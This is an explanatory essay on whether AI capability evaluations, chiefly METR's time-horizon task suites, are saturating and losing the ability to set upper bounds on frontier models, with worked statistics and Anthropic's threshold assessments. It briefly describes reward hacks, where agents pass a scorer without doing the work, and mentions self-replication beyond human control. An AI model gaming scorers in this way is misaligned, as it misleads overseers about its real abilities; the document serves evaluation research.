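# Whether AI capability evaluations are approaching a measurement wall, and how the design of task suites limits what they can measure

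## What capability evaluations measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluator gives each system the same fixed set of tasks, applies the same scoring rules, and reports how many tasks the system completed or a figure calculated from that count. Researchers call the tasks and scoring rules together a benchmark or a *task suite*. Some suites consist of exam questions, such as the roughly doctoral-level science questions in GPQA. Others consist of practical work, such as repairing a program or training a classifier.

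Developers use the results to decide how a model may be released and what safeguards it needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. The capabilities of concern include developing biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself beyond human control. The paper came out of METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. Governments are also interested in these evaluations. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, and its guide to the rules for frontier developers covers California, New York, Illinois and the European Union.

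As of 2026, the strongest models solve nearly all the tasks in many suites. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault of particular tests or a limit of testing in general.

### Running an agent on a task

A language model alone only produces text. To test it on practical work, evaluators build an agent by combining the model with a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that each of METR's tasks has three parts: written instructions, a field for the solution, and a scorer, a function that judges the solution automatically. People who attempt the task for comparison get the same three parts.

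One of the harder tasks gives the agent a Python program that tests trading strategies. The agent has to make it run faster, ideally thirty times faster, by writing custom code for graphics processors, without losing any of the program's functions. A skilled person would need about eight hours. Success on such a task can be partial, but METR converts every result into a pass or a fail. When the scorer produces a number, the pass mark represents human performance. On one group of research tasks, for example, it is the average score that people reached in runs of seven to nine hours.

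METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it six times independently on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on time and on the amount of text it may process. Afterwards, software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent got a passing score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks. Much of that labour goes into making the scores accurate, because a broken tool makes a model look weaker than it is and an unnoticed reward hack makes it look stronger.

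### The 50% time horizon

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks. METR therefore gives each task a *human baseline*, the time a qualified person took to complete it, and expresses a model's ability in the same unit. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which a curve fitted to the model's results predicts a 50% success rate.

In one task in METR's suite, an agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example files. The human baseline is 56 minutes. A model with a *50% time horizon* of 56 minutes has an even chance of completing tasks of that length in the suite, a better chance on shorter ones and a worse chance on longer ones. Kwa and colleagues estimated this horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The *80% time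 horizon* is the same measure with an 80% success rate, and in their data it was four to six times shorter than the same model's 50% horizon.

A system that succeeds half the time overall may always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Reliability* therefore means how consistently a system succeeds both on repeated attempts at one task and across varied tasks of the same kind.

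A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a human, though many readers take it to be the length of time an AI can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in half an hour, and the horizon does not measure how long it could keep going. Volume alone does not make a task long, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a METR note of January 2026, Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, where "serial" means that the steps have to come one after another.

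METR compares its human baselines to the work of a new hire or a freelance contractor who has never seen the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's usual work.

### The tasks in TH1.1

Most of METR's 2026 figures are based on *TH1.1*, a task suite that METR released in January 2026 and described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Its 228 tasks come from three sources and are grouped into 79 families of closely related tasks.

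| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four file names |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software, machine learning and security tasks, such as fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
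| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 5 | About 8 hours | Difficult research problems in machine learning |

The suite's tasks are all done at a computer and have clear success criteria that software can check. METR researcher David Rein gave some reasons for this narrow range in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that the risks that most concern METR involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research, that developers concentrate on these fields, and that writing a program to check code is far easier than writing one to judge a short story. So the suite's *task distribution*, the wider population of tasks it is supposed to represent, is something like well-specified technical work, not intellectual work in general.

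The 228 tasks are also spread unevenly across difficulty levels. The 66 shortest are included to measure models from before 2023 and provide little information about current ones. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Tasks in the same family provide less independent evidence, since an agent that can do one can often do the others. METR allows for this by weighting each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as two tasks.

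### Ranking, rates and upper bounds

Evaluators put the results of a suite to at least three uses, and a suite can serve one of them well and another badly.

The simplest use of a capability evaluation is to rank models. This requires tasks that some of the models pass and others fail. Beyond that, the tasks' absolute difficulty hardly matters. If METR picked unusually easy tasks of a given length, all the models' time horizons would rise together, and their order would mostly stay the same. This is why Kwa, in his note, puts somewhat more trust in comparisons between models than in any one model's horizon, though he sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

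Estimating the rate of progress requires a scale that spans several generations of models, but the individual measurements can be fairly imprecise. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings. If the estimate for GPT-2 were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by one. Using data of this kind, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a threshold based on the rate of progress from Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy. The company will treat the threshold as met when it observes or expects capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to AI research, and when automation of that research is a plausible cause.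 If models came to solve nearly every task in a suite partway through such a period, its scores would be misleading, because they cannot pass 100% and would flatten out even while the models improved faster.

Setting an *upper bound* is the most demanding of the three. An upper bound is a level of ability that the evaluation indicates a model does not exceed, and developers use it to rule out a dangerous capability. Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, explains in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing their models partly by citing such bounds on risk. An evaluation can set an upper bound only if the model fails some of the tasks. If a model fails nearly every 30-hour task in a relevant suite, we can reasonably infer that it could not complete a dangerous project that would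 take an expert two weeks. If it passes them all, we can't tell from the results whether it could complete the project.

An upper bound therefore requires a good number of tasks that the model fails for lack of ability rather than because of a poor scaffold or a faulty scorer. Chan gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, for which TH1.1 had too few such tasks. The model's estimated 50% time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The 12-hour estimate was still informative for ranking models, but the interval was nearly useless for showing that the model could not do a week's work.

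### Saturation, ceilings and walls

A task suite is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly every task, so scores no longer separate them. Rein describes this as the usual outcome for a benchmark: models do poorly at first, and developers improve them until there is nothing left to gain. The final score is often below 100% because of *label noise*, the share of tasks that are broken, unfair or wrongly scored.

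Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give a stricter definition of saturation, in which the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If they meet only the first condition, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks they studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. That count probably includes some stagnated benchmarks, because the index treats the best score so far as the limit, so five leading models that all do equally badly also produce a high value.

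A *measurement ceiling* is the level of ability above which a particular task suite gives no usable estimate. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, TH1.1. This ceiling is well below the length of the longest task, about 30 hours, because the suite has too few very long tasks to give a reliable estimate. The ceiling is specific to TH1.1's 228 tasks, and a different set would have a different ceiling.

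A *measurement wall* would be more serious than the saturation of a single suite. It is a claimed situation in which evaluators cannot raise their ceilings as fast as models improve. A single saturated suite cannot establish this, because it measures neither rate. On TH1.1, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Suppose that models reach a ceiling of 16 hours today, and evaluators begin work on a suite with a ceiling of 64 hours. If the trend continues, models will reach the new ceiling after two doublings, or 262 days. If the new suite is ready in six months, it will give useful readings for almost three months. If it takes ten months, models will have passed its ceiling before anyone can use it. The old suite is saturated in both cases.

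METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called TH1.1 "nearly saturated" only weeks after its release. Taken alone, this means that METR had set the suite's ceiling too low for the models of that winter. By November METR was reporting on a further set, *TH2*, with tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as far longer and more open-ended. METR can therefore raise the ceiling, but it is unclear whether it can do so fast enough. Its November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

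In some fields, new tests are still easy to make. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes how staff at the research organisation laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems to find the step in the manual that first used each part. Top models scored around 40%, so there was evidently no general measurement wall. But a furniture puzzle puts no upper bound on a model's skill at hacking or AI research, so there could still be a wall in the fields where safety policies need such a bound.

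Regulators may have trouble measuring capabilities well before evaluators do. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), which ran the study of 60 benchmarks, warns that official lists of fixed benchmarks often cannot be updated as fast as the benchmarks go stale. A rule that names specific tests therefore limits how much capability regulators can measure until the rule is changed.

Some researchers, including Chan, argue that capability evaluations are approaching a wall because models are starting to improve faster than people can build tests hard enough to find their limits. They say that each new suite costs more and takes longer to build than the last, and that soon no score on an existing benchmark will rule out a dangerous capability.

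Others reply that the limit depends on how reliable a system has to be. A suite with nothing left to measure at a 50% success rate may still have a great deal to measure at 98% or 99%, the level some real work requires.

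## How a task suite stops telling strong models apart

A task suite can stop distinguishing between strong models well before any of them solves every task. This happens with TH1.1 because of the curve METR fits to each model's results and the small number of tasks that determine the curve's upper end.

### The curve behind a time horizon

METR assumes that an AI's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. Alexander Barry of METR sets out the version used for TH1.1 in a note of March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*:

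success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length in human working time and h is the AI's 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is σ(0), or one half.

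The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If p is the probability of success, then

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success if the slope is 1. If the slope is 0.6, it cuts them by only about a third, so success declines slowly over a wide range of lengths.

Solving the same equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

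p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. A model with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and a model with a slope of 0.6 has one about a tenth as long. Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons in the original paper corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

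The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which together set the horizon at every success rate. Thomas Kwa points out in his January 2026 note for METR that better results on tasks a model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, because they make the whole curve shallower. The formula would give Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure would mostly reflect the assumed shape of the curve.

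METR fits a separate curve for each AI, using the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. For each task, it takes the share S of attempts that succeeded, calculates S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p), and multiplies this by the weight for the task's family. It then chooses the h and β that give the highest total across all tasks. The logarithms penalize confident mistakes heavily. A failure scores −0.7 on a task where the curve predicted 50% success, and −6.9 where it predicted 99.9%.

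Nguyen and Fithian say the method applies item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates both people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same answers. METR adds to this by tying difficulty to how long a task takes people.

### Which tasks carry the information

Suppose that two models have 50% horizons of 12 and 24 hours, and that both have a slope of 0.6. On TH1.1's trend since 2023, a gap of this size represents more than four months of progress. The formula predicts these success rates:

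| Task length | 12-hour horizon | 24-hour horizon | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 98.7% | 0.6 |
| 30 minutes | 87% | 91% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% | 9 |
| 16 hours | 46% | 56% | 10 |
| 30 hours | 37% | 47% | 10 |

If the suite has five 16-hour tasks, the weaker model will solve 2.3 of them on average and the stronger one 2.8. If each model gets one pass-or-fail attempt at each task and the results are independent, the stronger model will solve more tasks only about half the time and fewer about a quarter of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 185 tasks of that length for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

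The table also shows why easy tasks are of so little use. A small increase in log h raises the success rate by β × p(1 − p) times that increase, and the random variation in a single pass-or-fail result has variance p(1 − p). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives the statistical information that one result contains about the horizon:

information = β² × p(1 − p)

A task's result is most informative when the model's success rate, p, is 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. This value falls to 0.16 at 80% and 0.02 at 98%. Very hard tasks have the same drawback, since a nearly certain failure is as uninformative as a nearly certain success.

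Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the suite's 82 shortest tasks, which take up to four minutes. Together they provide about as much information about its horizon as six tasks that it solves half the time. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that one curve holds for tasks from a few seconds to more than a day long. The model succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so each of those provided less than a quarter as much information as a task it solves half the time.

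Running the same tasks more often does little to help tell strong models apart. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the AI either always passed or always failed the task. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be about 60%. Six attempts at one 16-hour task therefore provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of six such tasks.

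The slope matters too, because the information depends on its square. If a model had an even chance of solving each of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the tasks were independent, a slope of 1 would let METR determine the model's horizon to within a factor of about 2 in each direction. With a slope of 0.6, the factor would be 3.2. Kwa reports that METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for the strongest models.

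### Resampling the tasks

METR treats its tasks as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much the horizon would change with a different sample. It does this by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples from the existing one.

For each new sample, METR draws task families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as it started with. Some families appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. METR then draws tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task. It recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. METR repeats this process many times, and the 95% confidence interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded horizons. Kwa estimates that reproducing METR's results takes around 300,000 curve fits, most of them for these intervals.

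When a model is near the ceiling, some of the new samples contain hardly any long tasks that it failed. For those samples, the fitted curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks. The model's results on many medium-length tasks limit how far the horizon can fall, so the interval stretches much further upwards than downwards.

METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, show how much the long tasks matter. With the original suite, METR put the model's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of the interval was about 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In TH1.1, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate rose only slightly, to 5 hours 20 minutes, but the upper end of the interval fell to 12 hours.

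These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited sample of tasks and attempts. They don't account for any error in the recorded task lengths, or for the possibility that a logistic curve is the wrong one to fit.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

According to the log on its results page, METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, about three weeks after releasing TH1.1. The first estimate was about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

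The interval remained very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours, while Chan quotes an upper end of 60. In January, Cotra had forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The results for Opus 4.6 were therefore compatible both with almost no improvement on Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, and with a horizon already above her 80th percentile for December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

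The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out only two months earlier, so METR's chart appeared to show a sudden acceleration. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues more cautiously that the interval is too wide to tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task might have changed the original estimate of 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20.

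The formula shows why METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass 41% of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would pass 51%. Even the longest tasks in TH1.1 would separate the two by only ten percentage points. A measurement above 16 hours is still evidence that a model is strong, but the exact figure is of little use.

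### Analysis choices near the ceiling

When a suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon, any sensible curve fitted to the results will cross 50% at about the same task length. When the horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, there are few results beyond it, so the estimated horizon depends more on the analyst's assumptions.

One example is a mistake that METR corrected in March. Its fitting procedure included regularization, a penalty meant to keep a fit from reaching extreme values when data are scarce. The penalty grew with the square of β, so it made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

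A simplified case shows why a shallow curve inflates a strong model's horizon. Suppose the results establish only that a model succeeds 80% of the time on 1.2-hour tasks. Under the formula, its 50% horizon is 8.7 hours if the slope is 0.7, 12 hours if it is 0.6, and 19 hours if it is 0.5.

Barry's note for METR compares the standard curve with about ten alternatives. Some make the success rate approach 100% more slowly on short tasks, or cap it at 99.5%. Others use a different measure of fit, or average the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 on the 50% horizon and 2 on the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave recent models a 50% horizon up to 35% lower than the standard curve did, and the effect on other models was generally smaller.

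Barry also replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, perhaps through carelessness. A steep curve would predict almost certain success on those tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. It therefore settles on a shallower curve, which reaches 50% later. When Barry removed these failures, a steeper curve fitted best.

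The distortion also appears in the middle of the range. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 91% on 16-minute tasks and 81% on 1.1-hour tasks. The model's actual success rate on tasks in this range was 94%, higher than the prediction for even the shortest of them.

A few results can also shift the curve when a model is some way below the ceiling. The December 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* discusses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon METR had estimated at 59 minutes. The model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, which would suggest a horizon of more than an hour. But it failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

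One remedy is to estimate a single slope for all models, so that a few odd failures cannot flatten one model's curve. Barry tested this by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting each model's results on it from the rest. The shared slope gave the best predictions of the methods he tried. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison using their own 12 measures, and the shared slope did better than METR's standard method on 11. Barry's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a half.

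Nguyen and Fithian then let the curve bend more freely while keeping the same slope for all models. For the strongest models, the curves with and without this added flexibility nearly coincided. This suggests that the slope affects these models' horizons more than the finer shape of the curve does.

The choice of curve is still a smaller problem than the shortage of long tasks. Estimates of 8 and 12 hours both lie well inside an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Barry considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty. He also finds other reasons to think 12 hours is too high, including errors in the task lengths and a lower result when he used only the private tasks. Twelve hours may therefore be towards the upper end of the plausible central estimates, though results from the suite don't rule out a much longer horizon.

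### Comparing two models

Two models on METR's chart may be distinguishable even if their intervals overlap. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but much of the width comes from the chance that it picked unusually easy or hard tasks, which would move both models' horizons together, so the overlap overstates the uncertainty about which model is better.

Suppose the estimates of log h for both models have the same standard deviation, s, and their errors have a correlation of r. The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). This is about 1.4s if the errors are independent. If the correlation is, for example, 0.8, it is about 0.6s, so the comparison is more precise than either horizon alone. An analyst can use this by comparing the two models task by task, or by applying each bootstrap sample to both and recording the ratio of their horizons.

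METR compared models' results under two systems when it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running them, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes under Inspect (39 to 150). These intervals were too wide to rule out noise as the cause of the difference, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, as did GPT-4o.

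An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor does not change how fast horizons double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while individual horizons changed much more. Errors that grow as models near the task suite's ceiling distort the trend. The regularization mistake raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it made progress look slightly faster than it was.

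Pairing is also less useful when both models are near the ceiling. A task that both always pass gives no information about which is better, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where their results differ.

Even so, a task suite can still help compare models when it can no longer set an upper bound on their capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR therefore judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. However, it could not establish an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities, and said that capability tests alone could provide one only if it developed more hard tasks.

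## The argument that frontier models outgrow task suites

The argument that METR's Lawrence Chan made in spring 2026 has four premises:

1. Developers justify releasing frontier models partly by citing upper bounds on what the models can do.
2. A suite can set an upper bound only if it contains tasks that the model fails for lack of ability.
3. Frontier models now fail very few of the tasks in existing suites.
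4. Models improve faster than evaluators can build new suites.

Chan concludes that, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 probably no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

METR's trend shows how this could happen. Suppose evaluators had finished a suite of 32-hour tasks in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with its 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, the best models would solve half of those tasks by August 2026. By July 2027 their horizon would be about 180 hours, more than four working weeks, and with a slope of 0.6 they would solve about three quarters of the tasks. Some of the remaining failures would come from carelessness or faulty scoring, so the suite would provide little evidence that a model couldn't do a month's work.

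Chan accepts that people can still build harder suites, but says the cost is rising and the work takes so long that models may saturate a suite before it is finished. Running the tests also takes longer. Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information in July 2026 that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown expects models will soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely. Evaluating a model could then take longer than training it.

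### How long benchmarks last

In early 2026 the strongest models failed few tasks in some suites and many in others. On METR's suite, Chan counted perhaps a dozen tasks that Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.3 could not do reliably. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, compares five models on several agent benchmarks introduced in 2025. In the telecoms part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, all five scored between 98.0% and 99.3%. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, they scored between 44% and 62%.

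MCP-Atlas could therefore still rank models, but like Epoch AI's furniture puzzle it set no upper bound on dangerous skills such as hacking.

GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, was very hard for models in early 2024, but they saturated it barely a year later. By February 2026, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 all scored between 91.3% and 93.2% on its 198-question Diamond subset, a difference of about four questions.

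Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard questions from many academic fields, has lasted longer. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% on the full set. Claude Fable 5.2, announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 74.2% in November 2026. It could use tools and the earlier models could not, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, most of the room for improvement disappeared in 22 months.

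ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, lost most of its room to measure improvement in eight months. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in March 2026 in *ARC-AGI-3*, which reported that people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The standard setup could still rank models, since Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), but 70.3% was not the limit of Astra's ability. Evaluators can set an upper bound on a model's ability only after making a serious effort to get its best performance.

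### What delays saturation

In their study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues looked for design features that keep a benchmark useful for longer. They measured saturation with an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n]

SE is the estimated random error in the gap, and n is the number of questions. An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error. In the paper, 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

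Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index is calculated. If the top five models score between 85% and 90% on a 100-question benchmark, the index is 0.89, but it falls to 0.32 if they get the same scores on 10,000 questions. More questions make small differences between models easier to detect, but they do not make a benchmark harder, so a suite of 10,000 easy questions still could not measure a model's upper limit.

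The count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks also depends on an unusual formula for random error. The index divides by the square root of n instead of by n, which makes the error larger and the benchmarks look more saturated. Switching to n left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of the study's five categories, but it changed their order much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

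Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was modest and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The high figure for young benchmarks fits Chan's account of short lifetimes. However, the sample consisted mostly of benchmarks that developers and researchers already used widely, so new and obscure ones may have saturated at different rates.

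Several common precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks that required open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice questions, and varying the wording of the questions did not help measurably. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private showed no benefit either, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to establish that secrecy doesn't help.

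Careful writing by experts did seem to help, since expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. ARC-AGI was cited as one that had held up well, but scores on the later ARC-AGI-2 show how quickly such an advantage can disappear. *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark in May 2025. Opus 4.6 scored 69% in February 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% by November.

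These figures show how quickly benchmarks expire, but not how long a replacement takes to build. The replacement for ARC-AGI-2 came early. Opus 4.6 still failed nearly a third of ARC-AGI-2 only a month before ARC-AGI-3 came out, and the best scores on the new version were back below 1%.

Ordinary people can solve the ARC-AGI-3 environments, so a model that solves them all may still be unable to do an expert's work. Tests of AI research or hacking are harder to replace, because the new tasks have to be difficult for experts.

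### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

As Chan points out, Anthropic's own tests could not set an upper bound on Opus 4.6's capabilities either. Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic designed several tests that any such model should pass, so a failure would rule the capability out.

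One of these suites contained smaller versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A weighted score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4. Anthropic had to set the threshold at what the job required, because an entry-level researcher would not score 100%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, so the suite could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. A rule-out test can therefore fail long before it is saturated, as this one did while the model was still missing almost 40% of the available marks.

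The scaffold also affected the results. In one task, the model had to speed up code for AI chips. At best, it made the code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times faster and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model therefore appeared to fall just short of a day's expert work with the standard scaffold and to exceed a week's with the experimental one.

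Opus 4.6 still missed some thresholds. When asked to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the complex tests, short of the 90% threshold. But it had met so many other thresholds that Anthropic stopped treating the evaluations as useful evidence that the model had not reached AI R&D-4. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

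The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five, some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

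In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged Anthropic's staff survey to be weak evidence. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly answered the question again. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of them.

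The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could disagree at the 95% confidence level. The staff could also all agree and still be wrong, since METR's own experiments on programming productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not yet have evidence from public use.

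Anthropic relied on both the survey and an earlier promise to write a sabotage risk report, to the standard its policy required above the AI R&D-4 threshold, for every model more capable at AI R&D than Opus 4.5. This commitment reduced the harm that could result from wrongly judging whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Later assessments of Anthropic's models

Anthropic also changed the policy itself in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk. This makes Chan's first premise less true of Anthropic than it was. An assessment of overall risk still depends on what the model can do, but it doesn't have to rest on a single test.

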